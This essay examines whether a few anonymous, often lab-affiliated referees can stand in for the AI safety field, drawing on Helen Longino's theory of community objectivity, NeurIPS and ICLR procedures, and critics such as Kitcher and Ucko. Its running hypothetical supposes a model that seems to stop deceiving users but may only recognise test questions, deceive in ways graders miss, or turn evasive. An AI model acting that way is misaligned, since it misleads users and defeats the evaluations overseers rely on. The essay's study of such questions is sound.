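# Longino's theory of objectivity and anonymous peer review in AI safety: can a few lab-connected referees stand in for the field?

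## How peer review works and where AI safety research is reviewed

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers in a field to judge a piece of work before publishing it. In most of science, these referees, or reviewers, are unpaid and anonymous. AI safety is the branch of AI research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. Many of the people who know the field best work for the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which researchers usually call labs.

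The philosopher Helen Longino holds that objectivity belongs to communities whose members criticise one another well, rather than to individuals. In peer review, two or three people do much of that criticism. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method stops a language model from deceiving its users. Three anonymous referees, two of whom work for AI labs, recommend acceptance, and the paper then counts as peer-reviewed. The question is whether their approval can count as the field's.

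### From submission to verdict

At a journal, one editor usually runs the process. A large conference splits that job among several people. Area chairs each handle a batch of papers, senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, and program chairs oversee the whole process. NeurIPS (2026), one of the biggest machine-learning conferences, describes its procedure in a handbook, and the imagined paper would go through it roughly as follows.

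The first step is the desk decision, in which the organisers reject papers that break the rules, for example by being too long or revealing their authors' names, before any referee reads them. The program chairs of another large conference, ICLR (2026), also rejected every submission with confirmed "hallucinated" references, which cite works that do not exist, after at least three people had looked at each suspect paper. The organisers do not assess whether the training method works at this stage.

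Referees then bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers based partly on those bids. Conflict-of-interest rules remove some matches. NeurIPS keeps a paper away from any referee who has shared an employer with one of its authors in the past three years, including through part-time consulting. It also treats recent co-authors, doctoral supervisors and relatives as conflicts. But the employer rule compares referees only with authors, so if the paper on deception came from a university, the rule would allow two referees from labs.

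Each referee writes a report that summarises the paper, discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. The referee also scores the paper from one to four on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives it an overall score from one to six, and rates their own confidence from one to five. A confidence of three means that the referee may have misunderstood parts of the paper and did not check the mathematics carefully. Referees may also skip the supplementary files, where authors put their code and data, so the rules do not require anyone to rerun the experiment that supports the safety claim.

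The area chair reads the reports and drafts a first assessment, telling the authors which objections matter most. The authors can answer each report in up to 10,000 characters. They may describe new results but not submit a revised paper. The authors, referees and area chair then discuss the paper together, after which the referees and area chair continue in a discussion the authors can't see.

The area chair then recommends whether to accept the paper, discusses the recommendation with a senior area chair, and explains it in a meta-review. NeurIPS tells area chairs to judge the referees' comments and not to dwell on their scores. But an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous referees must write a justification as thorough as a full review, and according to the handbook such reversals are rare. So if the three referees agree about the training method, their judgment in practice decides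 the outcome.

### Who knows whose name

The standard vocabulary comes from *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), published by NISO, the American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries. The document replaces the older word "blind" with "anonymized". The table applies its definitions to the steps above and uses "editor" for whoever makes the decision.

| Step | Single-anonymised | Double-anonymised | All identities visible |
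|---|---|---|---|
| Desk decision | Editor knows the authors | Editor knows the authors | Editor knows the authors |
| Choice of referees | Editor knows both sides; referees learn the authors' names | Editor knows both sides; referees learn no names | Editor knows both sides; referees learn the authors' names |
| Reports and author reply | Referees know the authors; authors do not know the referees | Neither side knows the other | Each side knows the other |
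| Verdict | Only the editor knows the referees | Only the editor knows both sides | Everyone knows everyone |

NISO also defines a triple-anonymised form, in which even the deciding editor does not see the names.

People use "open review" for two separate practices, publishing the referees' reports and having referees sign them (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025, *The present and future of peer review*). NeurIPS publishes the reports on every paper it accepts but never the referees' names. It does require authors to declare their funding and competing interests, but only in the final version, after the decision. So if two of an accepted paper's three referees worked for labs, a reader could study all three reports and have no way of learning that.

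Double-anonymised review in machine learning is also looser than the table suggests. Both NeurIPS and ICLR let authors post a version of the paper online under their own names while referees are reading the anonymous one. NeurIPS forbids referees to search for the named version, but a referee who has seen it by chance may continue reviewing. Authors' anonymity is also temporary. For its 2027 conference, ICLR expects authors to be willing to put their names publicly to a submission whatever the outcome.

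The secrecy also depends on software. In November 2025 someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website both conferences use for reviewing, and collected the names of authors, referees and area chairs for a large part of the submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR began receiving reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment immediately after the names came out. According to ICLR's published timeline, OpenReview had rolled back the reviews and the papers had new area chairs by the end of the day after the alarm.

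### A younger custom than it looks

Something like refereeing began at the Royal Society of London in 1831, when William Whewell proposed that two Fellows report on each paper and that the Society print their signed reports. The first two referees, Whewell among them, disagreed so badly that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society kept the reports but made them confidential. Many scientists suppose that refereeing is as old as the scientific journal and credit it to Henry Oldenburg, who started the Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. The historian Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this story to a 1971 sociology paper and calls it mostly a myth, since Oldenburg kept tight personal control of what he printed.

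Refereeing remained optional for another century. *Nature* left decisions to its editorial staff well into the twentieth century, and its reputation did not suffer. Routine outside refereeing spread after the Second World War, at first because editors could not keep up with the number of papers, and gained prestige only later. In the mid-1970s members of the US Congress attacked the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, for wasting public money and choosing grants secretively. Scientists answered that review by colleagues was indispensable to science, and in the same years "peer review" became the common American name for it. From then on, in Baldwin's account, the referees' judgment "came to represent the judgment of the scientific community as a whole". The idea that a few referees speak for their field is therefore about fifty years old, and it took hold during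 a dispute over who should control research money.

### Where safety research appears

Fully refereed safety papers appear mainly at general machine-learning conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort the papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the rest at three conferences on ethics and society. After publication, a paper is checked further only if someone takes an interest in it.

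Workshops are small meetings, often lasting one day, that run alongside the big conferences. Their organisers also recruit referees, but the papers tend to be shorter and the review lighter. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, and NeurIPS lets authors submit the same work to its main conference, so they can use a workshop to get criticism from the audience first.

Much safety work first appears as a preprint, usually on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal or conference. Moderators check that a submission is scholarly and filed under the right subject, but they do not referee it. Many preprints later go to a conference, so a result may circulate for months before a referee reports on it, and some remain preprints.

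The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Authors often show drafts to colleagues, but nobody has to approve a post's argument before it appears. Criticism comes afterwards in public comments, where the author can reply, which makes the process very different from confidential refereeing. Scrutiny is also uneven, and a much-read post may receive detailed objections within hours while another receives none.

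Labs also publish a good deal themselves, including research posts, safety policies and system cards, which are released with new models and describe how the lab tested the model and what it found. Before publication, the lab's own staff check these texts, sometimes with help from outside evaluators invited by the lab. After publication anyone may criticise them, but critics usually lack the means to test the claims. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) complain in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that model cards, a similar kind of document, give only limited, high-level information. They argue that safety claims are nearly impossible to verify independently because outsiders lack access to the companies' data.

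Some of the field's most consequential claims belong to this last group or to the preprints. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a lab or regulator might one day rely on one when deciding whether to release a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work on safety cases from the UK AI Security Institute, the labs and several research groups, and notes that none of the cited work on alignment safety cases has been through formal peer review. It suggests that the field's short deadlines are the likely reason. The list is illustrative, so refereed work on the subject may exist, but it includes much of the work that people in the field would consult first.

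The conference record points the same way. Silva found 2,182 safety papers, of which only 28 had as their main topic any of four subjects close to the field's gravest worries:

- scheming and deception, where a model hides what it is doing (14 papers)
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11)
- control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to (2)
- biological risk (1)

The models sorted the papers by title and abstract alone and gave each a single main topic, so some related work may be among the 422 papers on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Even so, 28 papers in six years is very few. Three anonymous referees examined the claim about the training method, but such review is the exception on these subjects. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research, is one attempt to get more of this work refereed.

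Expert reports also cite unrefereed documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, cites a model card that the French lab Mistral AI published itself.

### How large the field is, and how much of it comes from labs

The size of the field depends almost entirely on how safety is defined. Under a broad definition, *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, produced the count and defines safety research as any work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That would include a paper on whether a medical image classifier still works in a new hospital.

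Silva's definition is much narrower. A paper counts only if it is mainly about making very capable systems pursue the right aims, understanding how they work internally, or protecting them, and if it is motivated by the worry that such systems could act against their makers' intentions, be used by people who mean harm, escape human control or cause a disaster. The definition excludes general reliability work. By this measure, safety papers made up about 3% of the 69,290 papers in the sample, rising from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The figures cover only main conference tracks, so they leave out workshop papers, forum posts, system cards and preprints that no conference accepted.

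All of these numbers count papers. There is no reliable headcount of the people who could referee them.

There is no good count of lab authorship across the field either. The nearest figure comes from Strauss and colleagues, who gathered 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" from January 2020 to March 2025. These included technical and policy research on reducing harm from AI or making models more dependable, before and after release. Companies account for 383 of the papers, about a third, and universities for the other 795. But the researchers sampled only five companies and six American universities, chosen for their prominence, and the companies' share would have been lower with twenty universities. The study does show that some labs are influential, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this kind of work than any of the six universities.

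A better count faces two further problems. The first is that bibliographic databases miss what companies publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the large open index they used, so they had to collect them from the company's site. The second is deciding what counts as a lab paper. Strauss and colleagues included any paper with at least one author from the chosen institutions, then for much of their analysis credited each institution only with its share of the authors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mark a reference as "industry-affiliated" if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors belong to one. The first method would count a paper by three professors and two Google DeepMind researchers as partly a lab paper, while the second would not count it as one.

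Authorship matters here partly because big conferences recruit many of their referees from among their authors. By ICLR's own count, about four in five submissions to ICLR 2026 had at least one author who was also serving as a referee. A field in which labs write a large share of the papers will therefore tend to have many lab employees among its referees. Authorship figures don't show how many referees of safety papers work for a lab, but the conferences have the referees' names and could count them.

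## Longino's account of objectivity

On Longino's theory, a scientific community is objective to the extent that people with different points of view criticise one another's assumptions and the community changes its mind when the criticism is good. Whether it matters that a referee works for a lab depends on what referees are for. A competent lab employee could catch statistical errors as well as anyone, but Longino's theory also requires referees to contribute to this criticism of assumptions.

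Longino first set out the theory in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), which examines research on human evolution and on hormones and the brain. Feminist scientists had been arguing that some research on sex differences was biased. Its defenders answered that if the methods were impartial, everyone had to accept the results, welcome or not. As Longino recalls in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, this response helped lead feminist philosophers to ask whether science is free of social values even at its best. Her own answer is that nobody can guarantee it, and that the useful question is which values play a part in a piece of research, whose they are, and how they get in.

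### What "objective" means here

People call a claim objective when it is true to the facts, and a person objective when they keep their own wishes out of a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* makes a similar distinction between product objectivity, which theories and results have when they represent the world accurately, and process objectivity, which methods have when they do not depend on a scientist's personal bias or on social and ethical values. The purest form of the ideal of accuracy is what the philosopher Thomas Nagel named the "view from nowhere", which the encyclopedia describes as a conception of what things are like independently of any perspective.

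Longino treats objectivity as a matter of process, carried out by a whole community, whose members may keep their values and interests so long as others can challenge the effects. Objectivity in this sense is different from both truth and detachment. Suppose the researcher who wrote the paper on deception owns shares in a lab and badly wants the training method to work. The result may still be true, and a professor with no stake who publishes the opposite result in good faith may be wrong. To judge objectivity in Longino's sense, one would have to check whether people who thought differently had a real chance to criticize each claim afterwards, and whether their criticism had any effect.

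These senses are probably not the only ones. *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013) distinguishes eight and argues that none reduces strictly to another. A community that is objective in Longino's sense is therefore not necessarily right, and its members are not necessarily free of bias.

### How data become evidence

Longino's argument starts from a gap between data and hypotheses, which usually describe different things. In the 1996 essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino writes that data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis is about causes, and that no rule of logic leads from one to the other.

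Longino's standard example comes from hormone research. A scientist finds that the level of a hormone rises and falls with some kind of behaviour. This counts as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already believes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. Someone who believed that the hormone was a by-product or effect of those processes could accept every measurement and draw a different conclusion. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the data alone do not determine which hypothesis to accept. A background assumption is a belief that makes data count as evidence for a hypothesis.

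Some background assumptions concern instruments. Pierre Duhem, the physicist and philosopher who first raised the problem in this form, pointed out that an astronomer must assume that the telescope transmits light from the sky and doesn't produce images of its own. Other assumptions, like the belief about hormones, concern the subject being studied.

The paper on deception can serve as an example from AI safety. Imagine that its authors put 1,000 questions to their model before and after the new training. Before training it gave 200 deceptive answers, and afterwards it gave five. The authors conclude that the model is safer. But at least four explanations would fit the same figures:

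- The training removed whatever made the model deceive people.
- The model learned to recognise questions of this kind, and still deceives people elsewhere.
- It still deceives on these questions, but in ways that the graders miss.
- It became vaguer about everything, so that it now says very little that could mislead anyone.

The figures support the first explanation only if behaviour on the test carries over to ordinary use, the graders know deception when they see it, and the model still gives substantial answers. Calling the model "safer" also requires assuming that this kind of deception is among the harms that matter most, which is partly a value judgment. Someone who worried more about help with building weapons might conclude from the same result that the model was more honest but about as dangerous as before.

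The researchers could run a better experiment by hiding test questions among ordinary requests and checking whether the deception returned. If it did not, the second explanation would look much weaker. But the new experiment would have its own assumptions, for instance that the model could not tell the hidden questions from the real requests. Those assumptions can be tested too. Longino claims that the chain of tests eventually reaches assumptions for which nobody has any evidence, and that the researchers have been relying on them all along.

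Longino denies that the general qualities scientists use to choose among explanations are signs of truth in every context. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five such qualities: accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Longino offers another list, gathered from the work of feminist scientists and writers. It also includes accuracy, but it has novelty where Kuhn has agreement with accepted theories, and a variety of basic entities where he has simplicity. Simplicity might favour the first explanation in the list above, since a model that has stopped deceiving people has one way of behaving, and a model that behaves well only on tests has two. But whether the simpler of two theories is more likely to be true depends on what the part of the world under study is like, and a belief about that is another background assumption.

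Longino thinks observation and logic are necessary for judging a theory but not sufficient. She calls her position contextual empiricism. It is empiricism because she regards observation and experiment as the firmest grounds for judging a theory, and contextual because the same data can support different hypotheses under different background assumptions. But if the imagined model had still given 200 deceptive answers, no sensible background assumption would have turned the result into a success.

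### Why the criticism has to come from other people

Scientists rarely state their background assumptions because they hardly notice holding them. A careful researcher can repeat a calculation or rerun a test, but cannot check assumptions she has not noticed. People's wishes can also influence these assumptions without any dishonesty. An author who has spent a year on a training method, or a company that wants to release the model, will find it natural to assume that the test measures what it was built to measure.

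Someone who does not share the assumption is more likely to notice it. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, gives an example from the study of apes and monkeys. Before the 1970s, researchers who studied dominance concentrated on aggressive encounters between males. Then many women entered the field, paid attention to different events, and showed that males who seemed to rank low could father many young by befriending females. The earlier researchers could have observed this too, but they were looking elsewhere because of their idea of dominance.

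In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001), the book Kitcher was reviewing, Longino finds the idea that knowledge needs critics in John Stuart Mill. Mill argued in 1859 that people who silence an opinion may be silencing the truth, and that even people whose beliefs are true forget the reasons for them when nobody contradicts them. Longino also discusses Karl Popper, who thought science advances when scientists try to refute one another's theories. Popper sometimes wrote as if criticism were purely a matter of logic, so that one person who reasoned correctly could do it alone. Longino replies that many lines of reasoning can connect a theory with a set of data, depending on what one assumes. A single critic, however logical, will tend to follow the line that their own assumptions suggest.

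Longino therefore widens what it means to justify a claim. Scientists have to test a hypothesis against data and also expose the hypothesis, the data, the reasoning and the assumptions to criticism from a variety of perspectives. Only a group can do the second part, so she attributes objectivity to communities. She does not think interaction alone is enough, because one influential person's preferences can spread to everybody else without anyone checking them.

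Objectivity in this sense comes in degrees, because some groups criticise themselves better than others. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, stress that these degrees apply to communities and their procedures, not to individual scientists and their habits. Readers have less reason to trust a scrupulous author's result if nobody in the field dares to object, even though the author has done nothing wrong.

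### The four norms

Longino sets out four conditions for a community to criticise itself well. They make possible what she calls transformative criticism, which can change what a community believes or how it works. The conditions supplement the familiar norms for individuals, such as accuracy and consistency.

A community needs publicly recognised venues, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A field would violate this norm if its journals printed new findings but refused to print objections to old ones. It would also violate the norm if all serious criticism took place in private, since outsiders could not learn from the criticism or answer it.

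The second norm is uptake. A community must not only tolerate dissenters but also change its beliefs over time in response to what they say. A field would have a venue for criticism but no uptake if its members published a new critique of a popular safety test every year, cited the critiques politely, and kept using the test as before.

Under Longino's requirement of uptake, a community may keep an assumption that critics have shown to lack firm support, unless it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other assumptions, values or goals. But the community must then admit that the assumption is open to doubt and lower its confidence to match. Suppose a critic pointed out that nobody had checked whether good behaviour on the deception test carries over to ordinary use. The authors could go on using the test, but they could no longer write "the model is safer" without qualification.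 They could fairly write "the model gave fewer deceptive answers on this test".

Critics and authors also need public standards to which both can appeal. Longino counts among these the aims of the research, rules of method, ethical guidelines and some background assumptions. Under these standards, members of a community must answer criticism that bears on its goals but may set aside criticism that does not. Outsiders who share only some of a community's standards can still hold it to those. The standards can change, because critics may challenge one by appealing to others. A community breaks this norm when its members judge work by rules they will not state, or apply standards only to people they disagree with. An editor would apply a standard selectively in this way by demanding a replication from every critic of the deception test but from none of its supporters.

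The fourth norm, equality of intellectual authority, bears most directly on a field with a few rich companies in it. Longino writes that a consensus must not result from "the exercise of political or economic power", nor from the exclusion of dissenting perspectives. It has to come out of a critical dialogue in which every relevant perspective is represented. Suppose researchers agree that the training method works because the company that developed it pays most of them, or because those who doubted it lost their grants or their access to the model. The way they reached agreement violates the norm, even if the method works and everybody has reported their results honestly.

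People with money or power can still argue their case under this norm, and others can weigh a lab employee's argument as they would anybody's. The norm is broken when money or position persuades people instead of the argument. In practice it can be difficult to tell which of them persuaded people, especially when the employee also knows the most about the subject.

Longino defends the norm because arbitrarily excluding some points of view is unfair to those left out and also makes the community's knowledge worse. Useful criticism can come from an indefinite number of points of view, and nobody knows in advance which will expose a bad assumption.

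### From equality to tempered equality

In the 1996 essay, Longino called the norm "equality of intellectual authority". She added at once that it imposes duties of inclusion and does not give every individual equal authority on every matter, regardless of record or training. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she called it tempered equality, which makes the qualification harder to miss. Without that qualification, a reader could suppose that a first-year student's opinion of a difficult proof should count for as much as a specialist's.

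Under tempered equality, every relevant perspective has a claim to be heard, but not everyone's judgment has to carry the same weight. That weight may depend on ability and education, as Lee and Schunn explain, but should not depend on power or wealth. In a discussion of the deception test, a statistician would have more authority about the sample size, whether or not they worked for a big organisation. Likewise, a fraud investigator might have more authority about what deceivers do when they know they are being watched, regardless of the size of their employer.

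The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes tempered equality as perhaps the most controversial of the four norms, and explains that any perspective is initially presumed to have something to contribute. People can lose equal standing if they refuse to engage with others or don't respond to criticism of their own views. This applies to insiders too, so a famous researcher who never answers objections should also lose authority.

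Deciding who is competent is difficult. Communities usually apply their own standards, and people who already have influence often set them. If a field counted someone as an expert only after they had trained a very large model, almost all its experts would have worked at companies that can afford to train one. The rule would partly test access to money. Longino's remedy is to treat standards of competence as public standards, open to criticism like the others. This helps only if the community considers objections from the people those standards exclude.

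### What peer review is for

Longino counts peer review among the practices through which scientists criticise one another. In a passage of the 1990 book that Lee and Schunn quote, she says that its function is to check that the data look right and the conclusions follow, but also "to bring to bear another point of view on the phenomena". Hearing that point of view may lead authors to change how they think about and present their observations.

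Two competent referees might write very different reports on the deception paper. One recalculates the error rates, asks for a larger sample and finds a mislabelled graph. The other asks how the authors know that the model cannot recognise a test question. The first report is useful, but its writer has accepted the authors' picture of what the test measures and checked only that they worked correctly within it. The second report could change what the paper is about. Its writer need not be cleverer than the first referee, but does need to approach the paper from a different position.

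A paper therefore does not become objective knowledge simply by passing peer review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Longino holds that practices such as peer review contribute to a community's objectivity only if they meet conditions of effectiveness. If all the referees share the authors' assumptions, or the authors can safely ignore the reviews, peer review takes place without the criticism it is meant to provide. Lee and Schunn later extended the theory to referees' verdicts, which also rest on background assumptions.

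### Kitcher's objections

Kitcher prefers Longino's position to the main alternatives, including one he had defended himself, and agrees that science needs some kind of democratic ideal. But he complains that she leaves the ideal vague.

He notes that Longino admits she only gestures at what tempered equality involves. She sees that letting the uninformed vote on scientific questions would be disastrous, he says, but it isn't clear how she would prevent it. Part of the answer is that her norm is about criticism rather than voting. A badly informed critic can still help by raising a good objection, though answering a bad one takes up the community's time. Somebody has to decide which objections deserve that time, and Longino offers principles for this but no procedure, so an editor who accepted her whole theory would still have to work out whom to invite.

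Kitcher also argues that she treats two separate problems as one. The first, which he names the Millian problem after Mill, arises when a community overlooks the correct hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent. His example is the primate studies. The second, the interest problem, arises when a community's findings are accurate but serve only some people's needs. His example is medical research, which concentrates on the diseases of rich countries and neglects infections that kill enormous numbers of people elsewhere. Solving the Millian problem requires a research community that includes people with relevantly different points of view, while solving the interest problem requires funding institutions to take account of the people they have been ignoring.

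The distinction makes Longino's theory more useful. In AI safety, the Millian problem would arise if no referee of the deception paper considered that the model might recognise tests. The interest problem would arise if researchers studied deception of paying customers very thoroughly and hardly looked at deception of anyone else. A more varied set of referees could do a lot about the first problem but little about the second, because by the time a paper reaches them somebody has already chosen the question and paid for the work. The two problems overlap, since people with neglected needs may also notice neglected hypotheses.

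Kitcher also objects that Longino's discussion of underdetermination is elusive. He cannot tell whether she thinks that rival theories often have equally good evidence, or only that people with different interests pick out different truths. Longino is more exact in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, which she wrote after the book he reviewed. Her argument requires only that hypotheses and data differ in content, so that people need further assumptions to connect them. It does not require pairs of theories that fit all possible data equally well. The four explanations of the deception test illustrate this. Further experiments could distinguish some of them, but the authors still relied on an assumption when they chose one on the strength of the first experiment.

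Kitcher is equally dissatisfied with her pluralism, the view that there may be several correct accounts of the same thing that cannot be combined into one. He accepts a modest form of it, in which two maps of a city can both be accurate though one shows the bus routes and the other the hills, but he does not understand what stronger claim she intends. Her account of objectivity does not depend on whether pluralism is true because, as she says, it assumes neither that there is one correct account of a process nor that there are many.

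### Whether an objective community can be wrong

Longino agrees that a community could satisfy all four norms and still believe something false. She says social criticism doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that earlier philosophers hoped to get from logic.

The weak point in Longino's account is an assumption that everyone shares. If all who study deception in models believe that behaviour on tests carries over to ordinary use, no one will question that belief, even if the journals are open and the discussion is polite. The belief may even grow stronger, because it will seem to have survived years of vigorous criticism that never addressed it. Longino's remedy is to seek criticism from other communities, but she concedes that the people who could have spotted the assumption may be too far away or not yet born. She therefore distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, in which a claim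 has survived criticism from every perspective available inside the community, from a broad sense, in which it has survived criticism from every perspective inside and outside it. Communities can achieve the narrow kind, but any claim to the broad kind is provisional.

Objectivity in Longino's sense does not ensure truth, but it gives errors more chances to come to light, much as a second medical opinion does. This is a reason to expect open communities to find more of their mistakes. Longino supports the norms with philosophical argument and episodes from the history of science, and does not measure how many more mistakes such communities find.

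One result from mathematical models of how communication affects a community's beliefs seems to pose a problem for Longino's account. In work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Kevin Zollman compared imaginary communities of researchers choosing between two hypotheses. When each researcher heard only from two neighbours, the community was more likely to settle on the correct hypothesis than when everyone heard from everyone, though it took longer. When results spread quickly, a few misleading early ones can persuade the whole community to drop a good idea before anyone has tested it properly. Zollman thinks this happened to the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors abandoned for decades in favour of the view that acid caused them.

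Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found that the effect disappears when the model has more researchers or when one hypothesis is clearly better than the other. Longino's norms also don't require quick agreement. Her norm of uptake requires beliefs to respond to criticism over time, and a community can satisfy it while several groups stubbornly pursue different ideas. But the models still give us reason to doubt that more discussion is always better.

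The philosopher Miriam Solomon goes further and doubts that we should look for objectivity in discussion. On her account, a community is rational when it accepts the theories that have all the empirical successes, or successes that no rival can match, and when its members' biases are suitably distributed. Biased individuals can even help, because someone irrationally attached to a failing theory may keep attention on data that only that theory explains. She would judge a field by the pattern of its members' beliefs, whereas Longino would look at how they answer one another. Solomon also studied the medical consensus conferences convened by the US National Institutes of Health. She found that they tended to take place after researchers had already agreed, and served to announce the result to doctors and insurers. Longino could accept that finding, because such meetings only look like critical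 dialogue, but it shows how easily an observer could be misled.

### Cranks

If communities must hear every relevant perspective, they might seem obliged to hear people who talk nonsense. If a man writes to every journal in the field claiming that language models do not exist and that hidden typists produce all the answers, does objectivity require the editors to keep replying?

It does not, for two reasons built into the norms. First, under public standards, a community only has to address criticism that affects its goals. Second, a person's standing depends on taking part in the exchange. Someone could show the man a model running on a computer with no connection to the outside world. If he ignored the demonstration and sent the same letter again, he would have failed to respond to criticism, and the editors could justifiably stop reading his letters. The duty to include a perspective does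 not entitle each person who holds it to unlimited attention.

A critic who rejects something everybody in the field takes for granted can seem ignorant, and is harder to judge than one who talks obvious nonsense. Experts may take the objection for a beginner's misunderstanding, and usually they are right, but occasionally it is exactly the criticism the field needs. Longino cannot supply a rule that sorts these cases in advance, since any such rule would rest on the community's current assumptions. Her theory does imply that those who dismiss an objection should give a reason, stated in terms of public standards, so that a third person could see whether it was a good one.

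### An ideal that no community meets

No actual science satisfies the four norms completely. Every field has people who deserve a hearing and don't get one, and money influences what researchers study nearly everywhere. If objectivity required perfection, no science would be objective and the theory would be useless.

Lee and Schunn treat the norms as ideals, which a community may approach more or less closely. Similarly, no measurement is perfectly accurate, but scientists still have good reason to prefer a better instrument. This reply seems right, but Longino provides no scale for the norms and no way of weighing them against each other. The theory does not rank a field with excellent venues and very little uptake against one that is responsive to criticism but admits few critics. It is less suited to declaring that a community is or is not objective than to judging whether a particular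 change to that community would make some criticism easier to voice or harder to ignore.

Longino also does not mention a practical obstacle when she states her norms. The philosophers Havstad and Brown start from the sociologist Bruno Latour's remark that, under conditions common in science, people who disagree with a result have no option but to build another laboratory. Someone who doubts a company's claim about its newest model may need access to that model, or a comparable one, and a great deal of computing power. Strauss and colleagues' complaint about the companies' closed data is of this kind. Even if nobody silences critics, journals welcome objections and researchers are eager to answer them, objections may not arrive because the potential critics cannot afford the experiment. In that situation, Longino's duty to include all relevant perspectives achieves very little unless somebody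 also provides the means to criticise.

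## What it means for a few referees to stand in for a field

Longino's norms describe a whole community, but a journal usually decides based on two or three reports. Daniel Ucko has studied that gap as both an editor and a philosopher. He joined the physics journal *Physical Review Letters* in about 2004, around the time the US government ordered its publisher not to review papers from countries under sanctions, such as Iran. The publisher refused. According to *Peer review's value* (Crease 2016), the order interested Ucko because it treated refereeing, like trade, as something that generates value. In 2011 he also became a graduate student in philosophy, hoping to work out where that value comes from.

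### Judging by a community's standards

In his dissertation, *Peer Review: Objectivity, Anonymity, Trust* (2020), Ucko argues that refereeing has its own kind of objectivity. To be objective, a referee's judgment has to follow the standards by which a community recognises good work, which grow out of the community's background assumptions and beliefs. The judgment does not have to correspond to the outside world, and the referee does not have to gather data on the scientific question. Suppose a referee recommends rejecting a drug trial because it had no control group. The recommendation would still be objective in this sense if the drug later turned out to work, because anyone applying medicine's usual standards would have made it.

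Ucko describes this objectivity as a balance of transparency, confidentiality, trust, representation and living up to the community's standards. An editor can rarely achieve all of these in full. Publishing the reports makes a journal more transparent, but a referee who expects publication may leave out a blunt remark. Choosing the two best-known specialists may produce reports that everybody trusts but that leave out most of the field's opinions.

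A year later, in an essay for physicists, *Embracing Identity in Peer Review* (2021), Ucko put more weight on representation. Some publishers hide names to keep bias out of refereeing, and others reveal them to make referees accountable. Ucko thinks both groups are seeking Nagel's "view from nowhere", which no referee has. Drawing on Longino, he recommends that journals recruit referees and authors from a wider range of people. He adds that funders and colleagues have already influenced a paper by the time it reaches a journal, so much of the opportunity to shape the work has passed.

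The dissertation and the essay give referees rather different jobs. The editor's choice among competent referees should matter little if their job is to apply shared standards, but a great deal if it is to contribute perspectives. If objectivity means keeping to a community's standards, a field with a bad standard could referee with perfect objectivity and go on approving bad work. Longino avoids this problem by requiring that the standards themselves be open to criticism. In an earlier conference talk, *There is no "I" in referee* (2015), Ucko pointed out that referees also assess a paper's importance and breadth of interest, which do not appear to have an objective standard.

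### A verdict is also a hypothesis

Even when a standard is clear, referees have to judge whether a paper meets it. Lee and Schunn treat a referee's verdict as a hypothesis, and treat the paper and its relation to what the field already knows as the data. The verdict that a paper is sound and important goes beyond anything written in the paper, just as a claim about what hormones do goes beyond a table of hormone levels, so a referee needs background assumptions to reach it. Two referees can therefore accept the same criteria and reach opposite verdicts on the same paper, and research on refereeing suggests that they often do. Lee and Schunn cite studies in which referees agreed about which criteria to use, but their agreement on whether a manuscript met them was so low that psychologists would call it "poor".

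This leaves room for bias that not even the person who has it notices. In one experiment that Lee and Schunn describe, people chose a manager for a construction company, a job that called for both experience and an engineering background. When the man was better educated and the woman more experienced, participants preferred the man. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' qualifications, only a minority chose the better-educated woman. Participants overwhelmingly justified their choice by whichever qualification favoured the man. They never had to abandon the official criteria, because they could weigh them differently for each candidate.

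In a study closer to refereeing, researchers took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and sent them back to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, citing "serious methodological flaws" in methods that earlier referees had let through. The rejection rate alone proves little, because the journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, and ordinary disagreement between referees could explain part of the result.

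Lee and Schunn also surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals and received 17 replies. About 63% of the editors who replied, or ten or eleven people, said they sometimes decided on the basis of one review. Half considered choosing a referee who disagreed with the author. Only 38% considered choosing referees who disagreed with one another, and most of those also said they sometimes relied on a single review. Negative reviews counted for more than positive ones. About 40% of editors never or rarely accepted a paper that had received one negative review, while only 20% said they would not reject a paper that had received one positive review.

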